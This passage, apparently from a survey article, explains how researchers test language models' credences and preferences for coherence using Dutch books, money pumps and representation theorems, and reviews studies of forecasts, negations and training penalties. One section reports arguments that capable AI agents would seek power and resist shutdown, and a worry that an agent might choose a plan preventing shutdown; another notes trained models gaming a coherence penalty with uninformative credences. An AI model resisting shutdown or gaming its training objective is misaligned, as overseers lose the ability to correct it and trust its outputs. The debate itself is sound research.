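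This definition doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, so a test can detect when they don't. The definition covers only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, and would give the wrong result for a model that lied.

### Whether coherence norms apply

An incoherent model is irrational only if it ought to be coherent, which Hofweber and colleagues argue depends on its training. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. A model trained only to continue text has internal states that serve to predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Its training text contains contradictions, so good predictions may contain them too. The researchers call such a model arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

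Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model further to produce answers that get higher ratings. If raters favor truthful answers, the researchers argue, the model's internal states can come to aim at truth and so become beliefs. Training on text selected for its truth might have the same effect.

An accuracy argument that James Joyce published in 1998 applies to a model that aims at truth. In this argument, the Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in both cases, which is more accurate because a lower score means less inaccuracy. Joyce proved that for any credences that violate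 the probability axioms, there are others that satisfy the axioms and are more accurate whatever happens.

One weak point is that human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false. Another is that a model trained for truthfulness has still learned from contradictory text, so its contradictions might reflect either a failure to be rational or success in learning its data. To separate these explanations, some of the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled how often the text contradicted itself. The model's probabilities tracked the amount of contradiction. The researchers take this largely as evidence that the norms have some effect, but a model that merely learned its data would show the same pattern.

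We can test the credences without settling this dispute. If they are incoherent, they can mislead the people who rely on them, whether or not the model is at fault.

### Why few studies test transitivity directly

To test transitivity directly, researchers would take three propositions and ask a model which is more likely in each pair. Few studies do this. The comparisons of cities and isotopes come close, but there the model is asked which quantity is larger, and even a model with coherent credences can give answers to such questions that form a cycle. Most researchers instead ask for one number per proposition. A single set of numbers can't form a cycle, so these researchers test other requirements of probability.

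An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), tested models using probabilistic identities, which are equations that any coherent credences must satisfy, such as P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). The models' judgments often violated these identities, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. When the models made the same judgment repeatedly, their answers varied most for probabilities in the middle of the range, as people's do.

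Two simpler requirements have become common tests. A model's credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1, and its credence in an event must be at least as high as its credence in any event that guarantees it.

A model can have incoherent credences and still rank propositions transitively. For example, a model with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain ranks both above heads and tails on a fair coin, and this ranking contains no cycle. But it violates de Finetti's axiom of quasi-additivity, which implies that anyone more confident of rain than of heads must be more confident of tails than of no rain.

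If a model gives one event a higher probability than another event that must happen whenever the first does, its answers can form a cycle when we also ask for comparisons. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate chats how much of the Donbas Russia would control at the end of October 2026. It gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the region and an 80% probability to Russia controlling at least 75%, although controlling at least 75% means controlling at least 70%.

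Suppose we also ask the model to compare each event with drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. If its answers match its probability estimates, it will rank "at least 75%" as more likely than drawing red, and drawing red as more likely than "at least 70%". But if we ask it to compare the two events directly, it may well answer correctly that "at least 70%" is more likely, and the three answers would then form a cycle. The ladders of improving outcomes revealed cyclic preferences in the same way, through comparisons with a fixed alternative. The researchers didn't ask for these comparisons of events, so the cycle is only a possibility.

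### The largest guaranteed loss

Checking one requirement at a time can miss inconsistencies among several propositions. De Finetti proved that a set of credences fits some probability function exactly when no combination of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss (a Dutch book). Andrews proposes testing language models by calculating the largest loss that a bettor could force on a model that bets at its own credences.

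We first list the possible outcomes in enough detail to determine which events occur in each. Let M_ij be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be the model's credence in event i. The bettor stakes an amount b_i on each event, paying b_i × p_i for a ticket that pays b_i if the event occurs. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst possible profit as large as possible:

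L(p) = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i(M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The limit on total stakes is necessary because doubling every bet would double the profit. We can write this problem as a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

Take the model with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain. The bettor stakes half a unit against each. This means selling the model two tickets that each pay 0.50, one for rain and one for no rain, at 0.30 each. The model pays 0.60 and gets back 0.50 whatever the weather. If it rains, for example, the bettor's profit is

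−0.5(1 − 0.6) − 0.5(0 − 0.6) = 0.1

No other bets guarantee a larger profit against the model. Suppose the true probabilities were 0.5 and 0.5. Each of the model's credences is off by 0.1, so no bet would make an average profit of more than 0.1 per unit staked. The worst possible profit can't exceed the average, so the model's largest guaranteed loss is 0.1 per unit staked.

In general, the largest guaranteed loss equals the distance from the credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any single credence. If the loss is 0.1, we could make the credences coherent by changing each by at most ten percentage points.

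### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this method on 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall in each range, and in each combination of two or three ranges. The model answered about each of these 14 events in a separate session. They repeated the test for 100 combinations of stock and date.

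The main model, GPT-OSS 120B, had an average guaranteed loss of 0.0021 per unit staked. The loss was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding could explain a loss of at most 0.00005. The researchers had chosen this model partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. Its average loss was the lowest of the 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199, so its credences were typically about 20 percentage points from the nearest coherent set.

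Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS much less coherent. The details came in seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, including one saying that they had drunk coffee that morning and another that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased the guaranteed loss, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which a self-described novice guessed a probability of about 70%.

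Those two notes might contain some evidence about the stock, but evidence should move related credences consistently. If a note instead pulls every answer towards 70%, the credences in an event and its complement will sum to more than 1. A news headline about the company, though relevant, also increased the loss, as did instructions to start by counting past returns in each range. Giving the model those counts reduced the loss.

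Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of GPT-OSS's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events at once, instead of one at a time, nearly eliminated the incoherence. The remaining loss was about what rounding would produce.

Questions about two stocks or several days produced larger losses. This is partly automatic, because a bettor can ignore extra events, so adding them can never reduce the guaranteed loss. But even with the same number of events, the loss was larger when the events were closely linked.

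### A statement and its negation

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For the sentence pairs, the labels were that the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers asked Jev whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not.

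They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B. They obtained Qwen's credences both by asking it for a number and by reading the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its first token, as in the approximate version of Hofweber and colleagues' definition. Each system answered 480 pairs of questions.

| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Same answer to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
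| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 32 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 11.9% | 57 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 200 |

The last column shows how many pairs had both credences above 0.5 or both below it. For each pair considered alone, the guaranteed loss is half the distance in the first column, or 0.032 per unit staked for Jev.

Errors above 0.1 were less common in the sums of Qwen's stated numbers than in Jev's, but the average error of Qwen's sums was almost twice as large.

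The two ways of measuring Qwen's credences erred in opposite directions. Its stated numbers summed to 1.05 on average and its first-token credences to 0.74, when both should sum to 1. When the label was "entailment", for example, the first-token method gave average credences of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not. Incoherence can therefore come partly from the method of measurement.

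To check for random variation, the researchers asked Jev every question twice. A coherent model whose answers varied as much as Jev's would have an average error of about 0.013, so variation between runs explains only a fifth of Jev's 0.064. Sensitivity to wording may explain more, since Jev's credence changed by 0.060 on average when the researchers replaced "not X" with an equivalent list of the other two labels. Putting all the questions about an item in one request made GPT-OSS more coherent, but not Jev.

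Errors can also depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday situations. For 14 models, the two probabilities summed to between 104% and 117% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they summed to 95% and 92%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism and a sum below 100% as pessimism, though a model that overestimated every probability would also have a sum above 100%. The deviation from 100% disappeared when the description stated the relevant probability, so the models could report a probability correctly when they didn't have to estimate it.

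### Events that include one another

The question about the Donbas belonged to a series of questions with six thresholds, from 70% to 95%. Filbry and colleagues gave three models ten such series and counted a series as a violation if any two of its six probabilities were in the wrong order. They also tested ten events with their negations and ten pairs of equivalent questions. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and test. When they answered related questions in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B had a violation in one of 30 scenarios.

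The rates for separate chats don't measure how serious the violations were, because a series of six events contains 15 pairs and a single wrongly ordered pair makes the whole series fail. The models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so they might sometimes give different answers to identical questions.

The researchers left out magnitudes because a bettor can make any guaranteed profit large by raising the stakes. But the loss per unit staked still depends on how far the answers are out of order. The Donbas answers were 20 points out of order, which guarantees a loss of 0.10 per unit staked. Answers one point out of order would guarantee a loss of only 0.005.

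If one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Li and colleagues reported how often this rule was violated and by how much. The second event's probability was too low by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen's first-token credences. The average shortfall across all checks, including those with no violation, was 0.013 for Jev and 0.033 for Qwen.

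The measured rate of violations can also depend on how researchers obtain a credence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used questions that require two steps, such as naming the mayor of the city where a certain person was born. They argue that a model should be at least as confident when it knows the city and only has to name the mayor as when it has to answer the whole question. A Qwen model violated this condition on 31.0% of questions when they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, but on 4.9% when they asked the model for its confidence.

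The model was nearly certain of almost everything, which left little room for one stated number to exceed another, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the stated numbers were more coherent. Its stated confidence in several incompatible answers to the same question should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

Some of the 31.0% may not be incoherence either. Suppose a model wrongly believes the person was born in Paris and can name the mayor of Paris. If we tell it that the city is Lyon, it may reasonably become less confident of its answer.

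### Conditional beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated a model's credences from its internal activations instead of its answers. They trained classifiers, called probes, to use these activations to give the probability that a statement is true, false or neither. In 12 models, they applied the probes to single statements and to conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

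The researchers used a three-valued logic in which the conditional "Given x, P" is true only if P is true and false only if P is false. The probability that the conditional is true therefore cannot exceed the probability that P is true. The probabilities for x, P and the conditional are coherent if and only if they meet this condition and three similar ones.

In every combination of model and topic, at most 0.21% of pairs of statements were exactly coherent, meaning that they met all four conditions. But most pairs needed only small changes to become coherent. The median root-mean-square change per probability was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for definitions.

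These figures depend on the probe as well as the model, and another type of probe found larger departures from coherence. Some evidence suggests that the estimates reflect how the models behave. The researchers compared beliefs with similar probabilities and measured how many of the model's other commitments each belief could survive. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, beliefs that could survive fewer commitments changed more on average when a simulated user disagreed, though most of the individual differences were too uncertain to rule out chance.

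### Consistency and accuracy

Researchers can test whether forecasts are coherent before the outcomes are known, which would be especially useful if coherent forecasts were also more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues examined this link by asking forecasting systems logically related questions involving, for example, negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities. One measure of inconsistency was how much an adversary could improve the forecasts regardless of the outcome. Some of the checks correlated strongly with the systems' Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy.

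Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern among their 15 models. The correlation between the models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy was 0.91. However, some of the models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, which may have affected their accuracy.

Joyce's theorem guarantees that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate, but the gain can be small, as in the example of rain and no rain. In the stock forecasts, guaranteed losses varied by a factor of about 100, while average Brier scores per forecast ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The correlation may therefore arise mainly because models with better knowledge or reasoning tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

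Coherence can also help identify which of a single model's answers are unreliable. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. For example, if the probability of rain is 0.3, and a train is late with probability 0.8 in rain and 0.2 otherwise, the overall probability that the train is late must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The study separated persistent errors from differences caused by rewording the question. Two models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average, while three had persistent errors that varied from question to question. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent. In all seven models, large departures from the law were a sign of an inaccurate answer.

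## What a coherence test can show about an artificial agent

A coherence test compares a language model's answers only with each other, not with correct answers as most tests do, so researchers can use it when nobody knows the correct answers. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS 120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the guaranteed losses averaged 0.007 to 0.008 per unit staked, more than three times the loss for the next day's return.

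### What passing a test implies

Andrews bases the case for coherence tests on representation theorems. Such a theorem proves that an agent's behaviour meets certain conditions if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, explains it. Afriat's theorem about purchases is one example. Because the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, a model that meets them can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. A model that has been checked against only a few selected requirements could still fail another test.

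Some representation theorems can't be used to test an agent, because they assume we know its preference in every conceivable comparison. Andrews therefore uses theorems that apply to a finite set of answers. One of them, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, provides a test of whether one set of credences and one utility function for money can together explain an agent's choices.

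Suppose a model buys tickets that each pay $1 if Saturday is rainy, or $1 if it is dry.

| | Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $60 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 80 | 30 |
| Tuesday | $6 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 3 | 8 |

Monday's purchase would have cost $50 on Tuesday, which the model couldn't afford, so the two purchases don't reveal contradictory preferences. But an agent that doesn't seek risk would buy more rain tickets than dry ones on Monday only if its credence in rain was at least 0.6, and more dry tickets than rain ones on Tuesday only if that credence was at most 0.4. If the forecast didn't change, no single credence explains both purchases.

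Andrews knows of no study that has run this test on a language model. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question using diagnosis problems. According to Andrews, it found that the models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their decisions.

An agent can pass a test of coherence without being good. If we reverse every choice of an agent with transitive preferences, the new choices are transitive too. A test of transitivity therefore can't distinguish an agent that always saves the most lives from one that always saves the fewest. Andrews warns that a model could meet every condition and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster whose credences are perfectly coherent but who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

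A failed test can also be hard to interpret. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may have an ability but not show it because of how the researchers phrased the question or scored the answer. Some failures may even be desirable. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either colour of ball from an urn that holds two colours in unknown proportions. This violates expected utility theory, but some developers might want an AI system to be cautious in the same way.

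### Whether anyone could exploit a model

Coherence tests can also show that a model is open to exploitation. Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper made this case in a 2025 conference paper, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*. As Andrews describes it, they observed that an adversary could exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. They also proposed correcting a model's outputs after it produces them.

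Few deployed models face such offers. A model that only ranks summaries can't lose money, and Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody could trade on the forecasts they studied. A shopping agent could lose money, but only if a seller kept offering swaps and the agent paid for each one. A spending limit or a record of past trades would stop a simple money pump.

An agent can look ahead or remember past trades only if it has the relevant information, and a model that answers each request in a separate session may have no record of the others. An adversary can also try many wordings to find a profitable combination. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked models about the same claims in Russian, with yes-or-no answers, and in English, with true-or-false answers. A bettor who bought at the lower credence and sold at the higher would have made an average guaranteed profit of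 0.15 per unit staked against Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.02 against the 3B version and 0.06 against the 7B version.

Correcting the outputs removes the guaranteed loss but may not make the answers more accurate. Dragonevskiy replaced the 1.5B model's credences with the nearest coherent ones, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the correction reconciled claims with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when it reconciled two versions of the same claim.

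Making a model's credences coherent can reduce the number of questions it answers correctly, even though it can always be done in a way that improves the Brier score. Suppose a claim is true, and a model gives it a credence of 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Replacing both with 0.4 reduces the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72. But if we count a credence above 0.5 as a correct answer, the model goes from one correct answer to none.

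### Predicting new choices

A stable ranking makes an agent easier to predict. If an agent strictly ranks 500 outcomes, a standard sorting method needs at most 3,989 comparisons to find the ranking, from which we can predict the agent's choice in all 124,750 pairs. Without transitivity, we can't infer how the agent will choose between A and C from the fact that it prefers A to B and B to C.

*Incoherent Values?* argues that we can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are reasonable and we can learn something from its choices in one situation about its choices in others.

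But predicting an agent doesn't always require a transitive ranking. Tversky's first participant had cyclic preferences that followed a simple pattern. The language models in *Incoherent Values?* were also fairly predictable, even though they often failed the ladder test. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 80% of the combinations of step and alternative, then used it to predict choices in the rest. Given one trial where the language model chose the ladder option and one where it chose the alternative, the statistical model identified which was which 91.8% of the time on average. The figure was 79.4% even for GLM-4.5 Base, which had the lowest score on the ladder test. When the researchers shuffled the steps, the average was 66.4%.

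We can often predict what a model will choose even if it has no exact ranking, if we accept some exceptions. Predictable choices aren't necessarily evidence of values, though. Suppose an agent always chooses the outcome whose description comes first in alphabetical order. Its preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function fits them perfectly, and we can predict its choices between outcomes it has never seen. But rewording an outcome could change its place in the ranking, and improving an outcome wouldn't reliably move it up.

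A utility function fitted to one list of descriptions is therefore weak evidence of an agent's values. The evidence is stronger if the function holds up when the descriptions are reworded, as it did for two models in *Utility Engineering*, and if the agent also responds consistently when an outcome improves, which the ladders test.

### Whether capable agents will maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how future agents will behave. They argue that certain "coherence theorems" imply that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have had. They conclude that highly capable agents, which won't do this, will act as if they maximise expected utility. Some add that such agents would probably seek power and resist being turned off.

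Critics reply that no theorem supports the first step. The theorems usually cited are about other things.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | A link between violating the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book theorem | Incoherent credences expose an agent to a sure loss | Limits on preferences as well as credences |
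| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates maximise expected utility for some credences | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they are not theorems and rely on assumptions that people can reject. Their most disputed conclusion is that preferences must be complete.

Suppose someone prefers a law job with a $100 bonus to the same job without it, but can't rank either against a career in music. If they could trade the law job with the bonus for music, and then music for the law job without the bonus, they might make both trades and end up $100 worse off. But their preferences don't require them to make either trade, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Unlike the resolute job candidate with cyclic preferences,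 who has to refuse a contract they prefer, they never have to act against a preference.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a general version of this result. The agent compares whole plans and follows one that was not worse than any other available plan when it started. If the agent knows what choices it will face and its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, it never ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have had. With backward induction, the result extends to uncertain outcomes.

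The result matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to make agents willing to shut down. The proposal relies on gaps in preference. An agent would have no preference between shutting down and continuing, even if either became slightly more attractive.

Gustafsson, who defends completeness, would object that the agent's rule depends on options that are no longer available, which he considers irrelevant to what it is rational to do now. Even if he is right, developers could build an agent that follows the rule, so his objection doesn't show that capable agents will have complete preferences.

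John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences choose dominated options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers that argument and also discusses the worry, called trammelling, that an agent following a rule to avoid dominated options will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. For example, someone who turned down a law job with a bonus to pursue music will now always choose music over the law job without the bonus. The paper replies that this behaviour comes from the plan, not from a new preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

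A critic can respond that an agent that picks a plan at the outset just completes its preferences immediately. This would be a problem for the shutdown proposal if the agent picked a plan that prevented shutdown, since it would then act like an agent that wanted to keep running. A critic can also argue that training might be more likely to produce a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, because that agent would need no special rule and might be simpler. No theorem establishes this prediction about training.

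The dispute leaves the case against strict cycles largely intact. An agent with a strict cycle wants to make every trade in a money pump, whereas an agent with a gap can decline without acting against its preferences. The case for full transitivity is weaker because, as with comparisons of confidence, no trade exploits an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about how A compares with C. If the agent can compare every pair, avoiding cycles makes its preferences transitive. Suppose it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C. If it didn't find A at least as good as C, it would have to prefer C to A, which would complete a cycle.

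Even then, maximising expected utility would also require continuity and independence.

Current tests reveal little about whether language models have complete preferences. Buchanan and Foster use a "completeness index" that measures how likely a model is to name one of the options, so a model that picked arbitrarily between law and music would get a perfect score. *Mind the Gap* left out the answers "equal" and "depends" when it constructed rankings. Models may also fail to recognise gaps in preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models almost never answered "can't decide" when the preferences they were given left two bundles of items incomparable, although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer.

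An agent's preferences could have both gaps, which violate completeness, and cycles, which violate transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found signs of both in people's choices under uncertainty. According to the paper, existing theories usually drop only one of the two conditions, and nobody has yet tested a standard model of choice under uncertainty that drops both.

### Coherence as a training objective

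Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model performs. Andrews suggests adding to the loss a penalty that is zero exactly when the model's answers meet the conditions of a representation theorem. For credences, the penalty would be the largest guaranteed betting loss. For purchases, it could be 1 minus Afriat's index. Unlike REPAIR, which trains a judge on a ranking estimated from people's comparisons, this method needs only the model's own answers. A second model could search for questions that the first answers inconsistently.

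Dragonevskiy tested a penalty of this kind on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Some copies of the model were trained only on factual questions. Others also received a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on two claims at a time. This penalty is |p + q − 1|/2 when p and q are the model's credences in a claim and its negation, and |p − q|/2 when they are its credences in the same claim presented in two formats.

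The penalty reduced the median guaranteed loss on negations from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that training had gone wrong by leading the model either to give every claim a credence of 0.5 or to give extreme credences that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Both patterns avoid the penalty because the credences for a claim and its negation still add up to 1, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 for a false claim and 0.01 for its negation.

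Betting on more claims at once would expose some uninformative answers. A model that gave a credence of 0.5 to each of three doors, exactly one of which hides a car, would face a guaranteed loss of about 0.17 per unit staked. But no set of bets would guarantee a loss for a model that was certain of the wrong door and gave the other two a credence of 0.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known, reduced the weight of the betting penalty, and kept the best version from each run. The table shows the averages over ten runs of each kind of training.

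| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, betting penalty and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Loss across two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Loss on transitivity (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| New factual questions correct | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten runs with the betting penalty met the standard for stable training. In a separate test, the accuracy term alone reduced the loss on negations to 0.118 but left the loss across formats at 0.137, so the better agreement between formats came from the betting penalty.

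The transitivity row covers credences in three related claims, such as that A is higher than B, B is higher than C, and A is higher than C. The loss is a third of the amount by which these credences exceed the triangle inequality's upper limit. Training on facts alone raised the average excess from about 0.01 to 0.06, while adding the other two terms lowered it to less than 0.005. None of the training bets involved three claims, so the improvement carried over to a kind of inconsistency the penalty didn't target.

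A low guaranteed loss can also be a sign of overconfidence. Before any of this training, Qwen 2.5 7B had a median loss close to zero, but it was nearly certain of almost every answer. SmolLM3 3B, a model from another family, was much less certain about invented things than about real ones, as it should have been. Researchers therefore need to report a model's confidence alongside its coherence.

Training for coherent preferences has the same weakness, since an agent that tosses a coin for every pair passes the tests of stochastic transitivity. *Incoherent Values?* suggests using its ladders to reward coherent choices, but flat curves pass the ladder test, so a model could earn the full reward without responding to the improvements. Known answers can discourage such shortcuts for factual claims, but for preferences developers would usually need people's judgments about which choices are good,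 and would lose the advantage of not needing labels.

### Consistency across roles

Before training a model to be consistent, developers have to decide which of its answers should agree. Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions and testing its answers only within that role. A model that books flights for several travellers may follow each one's ranking without error and still make majority choices that form a cycle, like those of the adviser with three teaching days.

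Giving a model a fixed role doesn't ensure coherence, however. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made a model's purchases substantially less consistent with utility maximisation.

Roles and wording should usually matter less for factual questions, but training on text can make a model's credences depend on them. In Dragonevskiy's example, half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 80% write formally, and of those who deny it, 80% write informally. A model that predicts their text perfectly will give the claim a credence of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor could buy a $1 ticket on the claim for $0.20 and sell one for $0.80, making $0.60 whether or not the claim is true. Training on more text from the same writers wouldn't remove the difference, because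 both predictions are already correct.

An author's style is evidence of what the author will say, so the model may be reasoning properly. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. This reply applies only when the developer intends the two questions to mean the same thing. Someone who asks for a speech by a flat-earther wants to know what the character would say, so the answer needn't match what the model says about the shape of the Earth elsewhere.

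For an agent that trades, it also matters who would bear the loss. If two customers have opposite preferences, a trade between them can leave both better off, so an agent representing both has no reason to make their preferences agree. But if the agent bets for one customer and its credences depend on how the other party words the offer, that customer can end up with bets that lose money whatever happens.
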